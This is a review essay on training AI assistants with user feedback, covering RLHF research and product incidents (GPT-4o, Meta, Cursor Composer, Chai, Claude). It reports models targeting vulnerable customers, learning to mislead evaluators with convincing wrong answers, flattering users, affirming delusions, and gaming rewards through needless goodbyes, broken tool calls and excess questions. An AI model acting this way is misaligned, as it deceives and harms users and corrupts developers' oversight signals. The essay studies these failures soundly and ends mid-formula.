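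To separate targeting from ordinary sales talk, the researchers paired each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. They measured how much more often the hidden goal led an assistant to exploit what the vulnerable customer had disclosed. Across nine open-source models, the difference was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. For Google's newest model in the study, the differences were 19.4 and 21.6 points.

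Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money trouble, typically by offering anxious customers relief and telling those short of money that the expense was a saving or an investment. But the models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who claimed to know a lot, and having nobody to talk to made no overall difference in the open-source models.

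Two newer OpenAI models showed no significant tendency to target vulnerable customers. GPT-5.4-mini sometimes promoted the company's choice, but was less likely to do so when customers had money trouble than when they didn't. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted it. So a capable model doesn't have to target vulnerable customers. But Jiang and colleagues gave the models their goal in written instructions, and a model that resists such an instruction might still learn to target vulnerable users if their ratings rewarded it during training.

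## Do real people reward flattery and convincing errors?

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments favored flattery because the researchers had instructed them to. Real people are harder to predict. They might reward a convincing mistake because they don't notice it, or agreement because they enjoy it. Most of the evidence on both comes from paid annotators, and it is more mixed than the simulations suggest.

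### More convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at looking right. They chose two tasks with known correct answers:

- **Reading.** Each question from the QuALITY dataset concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The model picks one of two answers and argues for it.
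- **Programming.** The model writes a Python program for a problem from the APPS dataset. The program counts as correct only if it passes every official test, of which there are 34 on average.

For the reading task, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in that task. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, compare two models' answers and vote. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

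Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

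| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved after training, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in reading and 18 in programming. These figures cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare errors on the same problems. Evaluators used the full three minutes for reading both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, they misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers, a higher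 error rate than random guessing would produce.

Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, such as made-up statistics, was more believable. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests. One faulty program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

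As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models using rewards based on true correctness. These models became more correct, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests flaws in the reward caused the problem. Other researchers soon asked how realistic those flaws were.

### A reward model without the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) inspected the original paper's code and found what they consider major bugs. They posted their critique in December, and the machine learning conference ICLR included it in its 2026 blog track.

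In the reading task, the reward models never received the passage during training. They scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was right.

During training, the model was also missing most of each passage, because the code cut passages to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model usually had to guess, so it could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. In the critics' reruns, trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

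The programming experiment had a milder version of the issue. Its code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense programs, which people find harder to check. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They argued that a person in a hurry can't check a long article either, and that training software often cuts off text. They also pointed out that they never told a model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. This defence is reasonable if the experiment is a study of badly informed feedback. But they had presented it as a standard RLHF pipeline, and few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about a text that neither it nor its reward model can read.

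The original paper also didn't make the omission clear. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive the opening.

### How far the correction reaches

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

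The corrected run shows that the reading model can learn to answer correctly when it has the necessary information. But the new model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and its arguments for those answers might be more convincing than before training. The critics did not repeat the human study, so the run doesn't show that the remaining errors are harmless.

In another run, the critics kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the full story. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. This doesn't fit well with their claim that the missing information entirely explains the original pattern, because the information was missing in this run too. The older model or prompts must also have contributed, but the critics had too little computing power to find out which.

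They corrected only the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. The reading experiment with the task-specific reward model probably has the same fault, since that model didn't have the story either. The programming result is more reliable, but its reward came from two easy tests, not human ratings.

This dispute also affects the case against training on user feedback. Williams and colleagues relied on Wen and colleagues for evidence from real people, and called it "likely a conservative estimate" for users because annotators are harder to target. Micah Carroll co-wrote both the Williams paper and the critique, so he was questioning evidence his own work had used. The Williams paper's simulated results don't depend on that evidence, but bugs may have inflated the effect Wen and colleagues found, so it can no longer be treated as a conservative estimate.

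Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Their doubts are only about standard training on annotator feedback.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

A rater can notice that an answer merely agrees with the user and still prefer it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers chose between pairs of answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and then estimated how much each feature affected which answer people chose.

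Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also rewarded truthfulness.

The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote replies that either corrected the user and explained why, or convincingly endorsed the mistake. Crowd-workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the endorsement higher 95% of the time across all misconceptions.

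This was a demanding test because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts at each endorsement, and the crowd-workers had no internet access. However, the crowd-workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the endorsements could mislead them but not flatter them. A user who believed the misconception would have an extra reason to like the endorsement.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score, the model became less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, it became more likely to repeat mistakes, and its comments on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text. Some sycophancy was present before this training began, so human feedback can't be its only source.

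### Three datasets, three kinds of rater

A larger study from Meta gives more reason to doubt that people generally prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to score answers from 0, for strongly challenging the user's claim, to 6, for explicitly endorsing it. On a test set of 299 answers, the grader agreed with the majority of human labellers 92% of the time. The researchers then compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets:

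| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers in the role of a user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users voting on answers to their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

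Even these modest gaps overstate the preference for flattery, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. The gap on valid factual claims was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Across all claims in those two datasets, preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree when they shouldn't have.

The datasets differ most when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, for example that a friend deserved to be humiliated. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers to such claims were 23.4 points more agreeable than the rejected ones. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly favoured answers that pushed back.

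Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to user feedback, which makes its 23.4 points worrying. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and rating tasks. Arena voters usually compare answers from two different models, so the more agreeable answer may also be better written. The study includes any type of claim with more than 100 comparisons, so some figures may come from fairly small samples.

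The importance of the claim didn't have a consistent effect either. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement depends on the raters, what they rate and the instructions they are given. They only analysed existing choices and did not train a model on them.

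### AI judges and user profiles

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that might lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic answers. They picked 20 and had a language model write two grading guides for each, one that rewarded the value and one that rewarded its opposite. None of the requests mentioned sycophancy, but the guide that rewarded supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position.

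They then trained a small Llama model with each guide. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10. This shows that a grading guide can introduce a bias that training enlarges, but not how often this happens by accident, because the researchers deliberately searched for values likely to cause trouble. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

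A model can also become more agreeable without any further training. In the same study's profile experiment, all 14 models inappropriately agreed more often when a matching user profile came just before the question, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the question. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the two. The users were invented and nobody rated the answers, but in a product that stores profiles, users would be rating answers shaped by those profiles.

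### How a small bias grows

A preference of a few points sounds harmless, but optimisation can turn it into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In the RLHF formula from the first section, β is the price of drifting from the starting model π₀. The policy that maximises that formula is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

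where ∝ means "is proportional to". Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. By the preference formula, the agreeing answer then scores about 0.2 points higher. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, the results of full optimisation are:

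| β | Agreement after training, if 55% prefer agreement | Agreement after training, if 55% prefer correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 0.4% |

A 10-point difference in raters' preferences can therefore produce a model that nearly always agrees or one that hardly ever does. The difference determines whether the model learns to agree more or less often, and β determines by how much.

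Real answers don't all get one of two scores. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it corrects it. For any mix of answers, the change in the agreement rate is

Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

with both the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's answers. Agreement becomes more common if it tends to go with high values of exp(r/β). When optimisation is light, this simply means that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. When it is heavy, the very highest scores dominate, so a few exceptionally appealing flattering answers can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

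The starting model matters too. If it almost never agrees with a mistake, training has few such answers to reinforce, so light optimisation changes little. This supports the earlier suggestion that stronger safety training could keep a model from learning to flatter.

One very good correction can also outweigh many slight preferences for flattery, so counting the comparisons that agreement wins doesn't show whether training will increase it. Under light optimisation, that depends on the average of log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer to a given correction. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine corrections, but only 5% prefer it to an excellent tenth correction. The nine narrow wins add up to 1.8 and the heavy loss counts for −2.9. The average is negative, so training reduces agreement if the starting model gives all ten corrections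 equally often.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 corrective replies to each. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then generated several replies per question with an ordinary model and kept the highest-scoring one. As they chose from more replies, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

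So the same reward model can make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, which may be why Sharma and colleagues saw mixed effects. The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which real training doesn't have. Even so, the average scores correctly predicted the direction of change in this test.

### From annotators to users

Wen and colleagues' evaluators earned a bonus for catching mistakes, and many users of a free chatbot will check less carefully. But users can also take longer to judge an answer, for example by running a program for a week before they complain about it. Chandna and colleagues' objection is weaker for user feedback than for annotator feedback. Rewarding arguments without access to the story is a bug in a reading test, but users often rate answers without seeing the documents behind them. Giving the model a cut-off story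 in training is a more serious problem, because the model may have lacked the information it needed, while an assistant that hides a failed booking knows that the booking failed. The experiment is therefore most relevant to answers that users rate immediately and can't easily check, and even for those its percentages aren't a reliable guide.

The evidence on flattery applies more clearly to users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that raters may favour agreement partly because they share the user's mistake. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as in almost all user feedback. The large gap on moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, as do the higher ratings people gave an AI for promoting a conspiracy theory they half believed. The much smaller gap in HH-RLHF, where crowd-workers played the user, fits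 less well. A direct test would have each prompt's writer and a stranger rate the same answers.

The amplification result holds whoever gives the ratings. It also applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt can include the user's profile. Training can therefore increase agreement with the few people who reward flattery, as with the gameable users described earlier, even if the average preference in a dataset favours honest correction.

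## What has happened in products trained on user feedback?

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards that trained GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people. Meta, Cursor and Chai have also described using live signals from users to train or steer their products. Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to publish.

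### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

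The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including adjustments to memory, fresher data and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of rewards for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

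An invented example shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward puts an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward puts the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If thumbs get a share v of the total weight, the honest answer leads by

(1 − v) − 2v = 1 − 3v

Once thumbs ratings have more than a third of the weight, flattery gets a higher total reward than honesty, even though the primary reward for honesty is still higher by the same amount.

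Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, which compared the behaviour of users given the new version with that of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company launched the model because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

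The A/B tests could hardly have caught the problem, because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on these measures whether or not its advice has improved.

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests showed and that the new model was more sycophantic, but it is less sure of the cause. It calls its explanation an early assessment, saying that the changes "may have" combined to produce the flattery and that user feedback "likely" amplified it. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI does not report in either of its two posts that it retrained the model without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which would have shown how much of the flattery came from that reward.

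OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems such as deception block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, take hands-on testing more seriously and announce even subtle updates. In its first post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users come to regret, but it would not help with influence that leaves people lastingly satisfied, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy videos.

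### User signals before and after April

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Willison was surprised that the company had apparently never used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in this way before. But it had been training on other user signals, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey's (2025) Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distilled version of their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

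People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on these choices barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). One person described the rise in ChatGPT's daily use as a "wow" bump. Engineers kept relying on the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

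If this account is right, the version that OpenAI restored in April had also learned from users' preferences. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, found that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March, before the update, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. So the thumbs reward may have made the flattery worse, but it can't have started it.

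According to passages from the same investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns before the launch, but OpenAI overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. Daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success, according to a summary by The Decoder.

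OpenAI has since told the Journal that it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and safety systems. But in a December 2025 memo, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should be at the top of LM Arena. These statements do not specify how much weight user feedback now has in training.

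When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained about the new model's colder tone that Altman restored the old one for paying subscribers. OpenAI later set GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported another revolt, even though only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day. Some of them may have missed its warmth rather than its flattery. But if OpenAI had treated their complaints as evidence of bad answers when training GPT-5, it would still have pushed the model back towards GPT-4o.

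### Chatbots that keep people talking

Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep writing after a reply, and whether they would press the button for a different reply. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. With the reward model, conversations were up to 70% longer, and about 30% more new users were still active after 30 days.

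The choice of signal mattered a lot:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward for keeping people writing lengthened conversations the most but brought the fewest people back. Star ratings were even less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars 84% of the time, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

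Irvine and colleagues measured engagement but did not examine how the winning replies achieved it. A reply that played on someone's loneliness would have counted as a success if it kept them writing. Their method did limit how far the chatbot could change. Choosing among four drafts can make any kind of reply at most four times as common, because at least one draft has to be of that kind. The researchers describe this method as a first step towards reinforcement learning, which has no such limit. Some results in the paper are still placeholders, so it is better evidence of what a company tried than of exact effects.

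### What else Meta's hearts rewarded

The needless goodbyes from Meta's chatbot, described earlier, are the clearest case of a model gaming a signal from real users. Han and colleagues also tested a version that gave hearts a third as much weight as the most heavily optimised version did. It drew 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and its helpfulness score fell by only 4%. They saw no repetitive farewells from this version and reported no visible gaming. But the share of its messages containing "bye" nearly tripled, to 2.0%, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

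More frequent goodbyes explain little of the most heavily optimised version's 28% gain in hearts. Even if goodbyes drew hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share of responses by 2 percentage points would add only about 2%. Much of the rest probably came from the version's tone, which the researchers describe as more positive and bubbly. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

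The model that predicted hearts also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward to counter the bias. The model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones as well.

Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading responses, and measured the change in tone with a sentiment classifier. They warn that this way of checking doesn't scale and could miss subtler changes. To address the problem, they tried different weights and kept the weight on hearts low. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

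### Broken commands in a coding agent

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on users' responses as they work. Cursor releases a version, turns users' behaviour into rewards, retrains the model and runs its standard tests. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

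Composer also learned to exploit two gaps in its reward. One involved the tool calls it uses to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor's training program used to discard any example with an invalid call. On tasks that Composer was likely to fail, it was usually penalized for a real attempt but not for an invalid call. The penalties made real attempts less likely, so Composer made more invalid calls on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

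The second gap involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but the reward never penalized asking too many. When monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, Cursor changed the reward. Cursor says the editing rate would otherwise have dropped steeply.

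Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, and that each attempt amounts to a bug report. That is reasonable for faults that users can see. But users couldn't have known that Cursor was discarding the examples with broken calls, and the company found the excess of questions through its own monitoring. A hidden bug can also stay in someone's code for months while still counting as a success.

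Composer currently gets feedback usually within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work alone for several hours before a user judges the result. The feedback would then reflect more of the work's consequences, but the user would have seen less of the work itself, which would make failures easier to hide.

Training on live feedback can also make a model interrupt users less often. Cursor used a similar method on an earlier model, Tab, which suggests code as people type. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, people would have accepted roughly as many suggestions as before.

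### How users rate conversations they may regret

Anthropic's chatbot Claude also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used these ratings to find out how people judge conversations that might harm them. The study reveals what such ratings would reward, not what Claude has learned from them. (Mrinank Sharma was also the first author of the 2023 study of sycophancy discussed in the previous section.)

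The researchers call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. A language model graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for replaced value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for actions that don't fit the user's values in 1 in 6,000. At the first rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

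Most often, Claude agreed too readily with what users already suspected; it seldom made up the false beliefs itself. In one group of conversations, people described glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was spying on them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Most patterns of this kind escalated during the conversation, much like the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated. In the cases involving actions, users typically asked Claude to write a message to a partner or relative, then sent it unchanged.

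To study ratings, the researchers graded over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-ups with the average for all rated conversations:

| What was at stake | Moderate or severe potential for harm | Signs that the harm had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
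| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The last column depends on whether users noticed the problem. People who sent a message that Claude had drafted sometimes later wrote "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. People who adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it and giving good ratings, even after ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Waiting longer for feedback might not have changed the ratings, as when a user never discovers that a backup failed.

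However, the table doesn't follow the same people over time. Each conversation has one rating, and the two columns cover different sets of conversations. The researchers often identified harm to values or actions by the user's regret, which partly explains the low ratings. They don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't, as Anthropic points out in its summary. Still, potentially harmful conversations received high ratings across all subject areas, so subject matter alone doesn't explain those ratings.

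A further experiment tested whether a reward model would reproduce this preference. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to select the best. Selecting from more answers didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. So the reward model didn't favor these answers as strongly as raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did little to filter them out. The model that graded the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

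### Flattery and gaming, but what about deception?

The cases support different conclusions:

| Case | Flattery | Gaming of the metric | Learned deception | Targeting of vulnerable users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Likely, through flattery | Not shown | Not shown |
| Meta's chatbot | More cheerful, but agreement not measured | Yes, needless goodbyes | Not shown | Not shown |
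| Composer | Not reported | Yes, broken calls and excess questions | Not shown | Not reported |
| Chai's chatbots | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Claude | Yes, in a small share of conversations | Users rated it well, but the study didn't test training | Not shown | Not shown |

Of these products, Composer comes closest to deception. Its broken calls kept failures out of the training data, but there is no sign in Cursor's account that they misled users. Training also rewarded needless questions, which could give users the false impression that their requests were unclear, but Cursor doesn't report whether any user got that impression. Meta's reward model could have favoured a pleasing but false answer over a duller accurate one, but this isn't evidence that false answers became more common.

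The evidence on vulnerable users is more troubling and harder to interpret. The Decoder's summary of the New York Times investigation lists nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalisations and three deaths. OpenAI and others say it is unclear how far chatbots cause such crises. In Anthropic's study, potentially disempowering conversations were more common among people who seemed more vulnerable.

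None of this shows that a model had learned to single those people out. A chatbot that flatters everyone equally will do the most damage to someone close to a delusion, and people in a crisis may ask a chatbot to make more of their decisions. Anthropic stresses that the users in its study were not passively manipulated, since they asked Claude for verdicts and scripts and usually accepted them. This is evidence against Claude steering reluctant people, but not against targeting, because the gameable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations also asked for approval.

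A company could test for targeting of vulnerable users by comparing its model before and after training on user feedback, using the same requests with and without signs that the user is vulnerable. It could test for deception by comparing how the two versions respond when a tool call fails. None of these accounts reports either test, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence about how common targeting and deception are.

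## Can reports of user dissatisfaction correct an agent's goal?

Cursor changed its coding agent's reward after noticing that the agent was asking needless questions. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes building this kind of correction into the agent itself. The agent would pursue measured results, such as better sleep or exam marks, and users' reports of satisfaction or dissatisfaction would adjust which results count.

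Silver has since left to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government investor in the company, says Ineffable aims to build agents that learn continuously and discover new knowledge for themselves.

### Rewards from measured results

Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", such as an expert's score for a health agent's advice before anyone has followed it. An agent trained this way can't learn to give advice that works better than experts expect. A grounded reward comes from what happens after the agent acts. A health agent's reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity. People can provide grounded rewards too, by reporting how tired they felt after exercise or whether a cake tasted good.

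This would prevent some of the failures described earlier. An assistant that claims to have backed up files but hasn't would earn nothing if its reward came from a test that restores them. But a measured result isn't necessarily a good one. Silver and Sutton also list likes, visits and sales as usable signals, and Meta's chatbot learned its needless goodbyes from a signal of that kind.

No single measurement covers everything a user might want, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests computing the reward with a neural network. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the rest of the world, and outputs a number. If a user asks to get fitter, that number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be based on their exam results. Users also report how satisfied they are, and these reports are used to fine-tune the network.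 A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

Two of the safety benefits Silver and Sutton see depend on how people react. The agent could recognise that it is causing concern or distress and change its behaviour. Developers could also start with an imperfect reward and correct it step by step. Their example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that uses all of the Earth's resources to make paperclips because that is its only goal. Signs of human concern would change its reward before it got that far. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when they see someone gaming the system. They concede that, as with human goals, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

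### Two levels of optimisation

Silver and Sutton describe the design in words, but it is easy to write down. Let r_φ be the reward network, where φ stands for its adjustable parameters. The policy learns to maximise the total reward:

π_φ = argmax over π of E[Σ r_φ(xₜ)]

Here xₜ is everything the network receives at step t, including the conversation and any measurements. A slower process, the outer loop, adjusts φ to raise the satisfaction S that users report when they live with the resulting policy:

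φ* = argmax over φ of E[S(π_φ)]

Reported satisfaction appears only in the second formula, but it still pushes the policy towards pleasing users, because the outer loop keeps whichever reward produces the policy that pleases them most. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton accept that one can view user feedback as the agent's overall objective, with r_φ as an internal reward built to serve it. On that view, the design is another way to train on user feedback.

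It does differ from direct training on ratings in one way. The outer loop can choose only among policies that some setting of φ would produce, so

max over φ of E[S(π_φ)] ≤ max over π of E[S(π)]

Silver and Sutton's network receives the conversation as well as heart rate, sleep and steps, so it could learn to reward a soothing reply. If it could use only the three health measures, no setting of the network would reward flattery directly, and training could not produce some flattering policies.

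### A health agent that learns to reassure

Suppose a company tests two settings of a health agent's reward network, each for six months, with users who have asked to get fitter. Reward A depends mostly on exercise and resting heart rate, and the agent learns to nag users. Reward B gives more weight to cheerful replies, and the agent learns to tell users that they are doing fine and that another day of rest won't hurt.

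| | Reward A | Reward B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks with a complaint | 30% | 10% |
| Resting heart rate at the start | 72 beats per minute | 72 beats per minute |
| Resting heart rate after six months | 66 | 72 |

If satisfaction is the share of weeks without a complaint, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.9, so the outer loop selects B. The company now has an agent that doesn't help users get fitter, which is what they wanted. This happens without any intent to deceive. The policy has learned to have pleasant conversations, the outer loop has compared complaint rates, and every reassuring message may even be true.

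The company could add the health result to the outer loop's score, with k points for each beat by which the heart rate falls. Reward A then wins if

0.7 + 6k > 0.9

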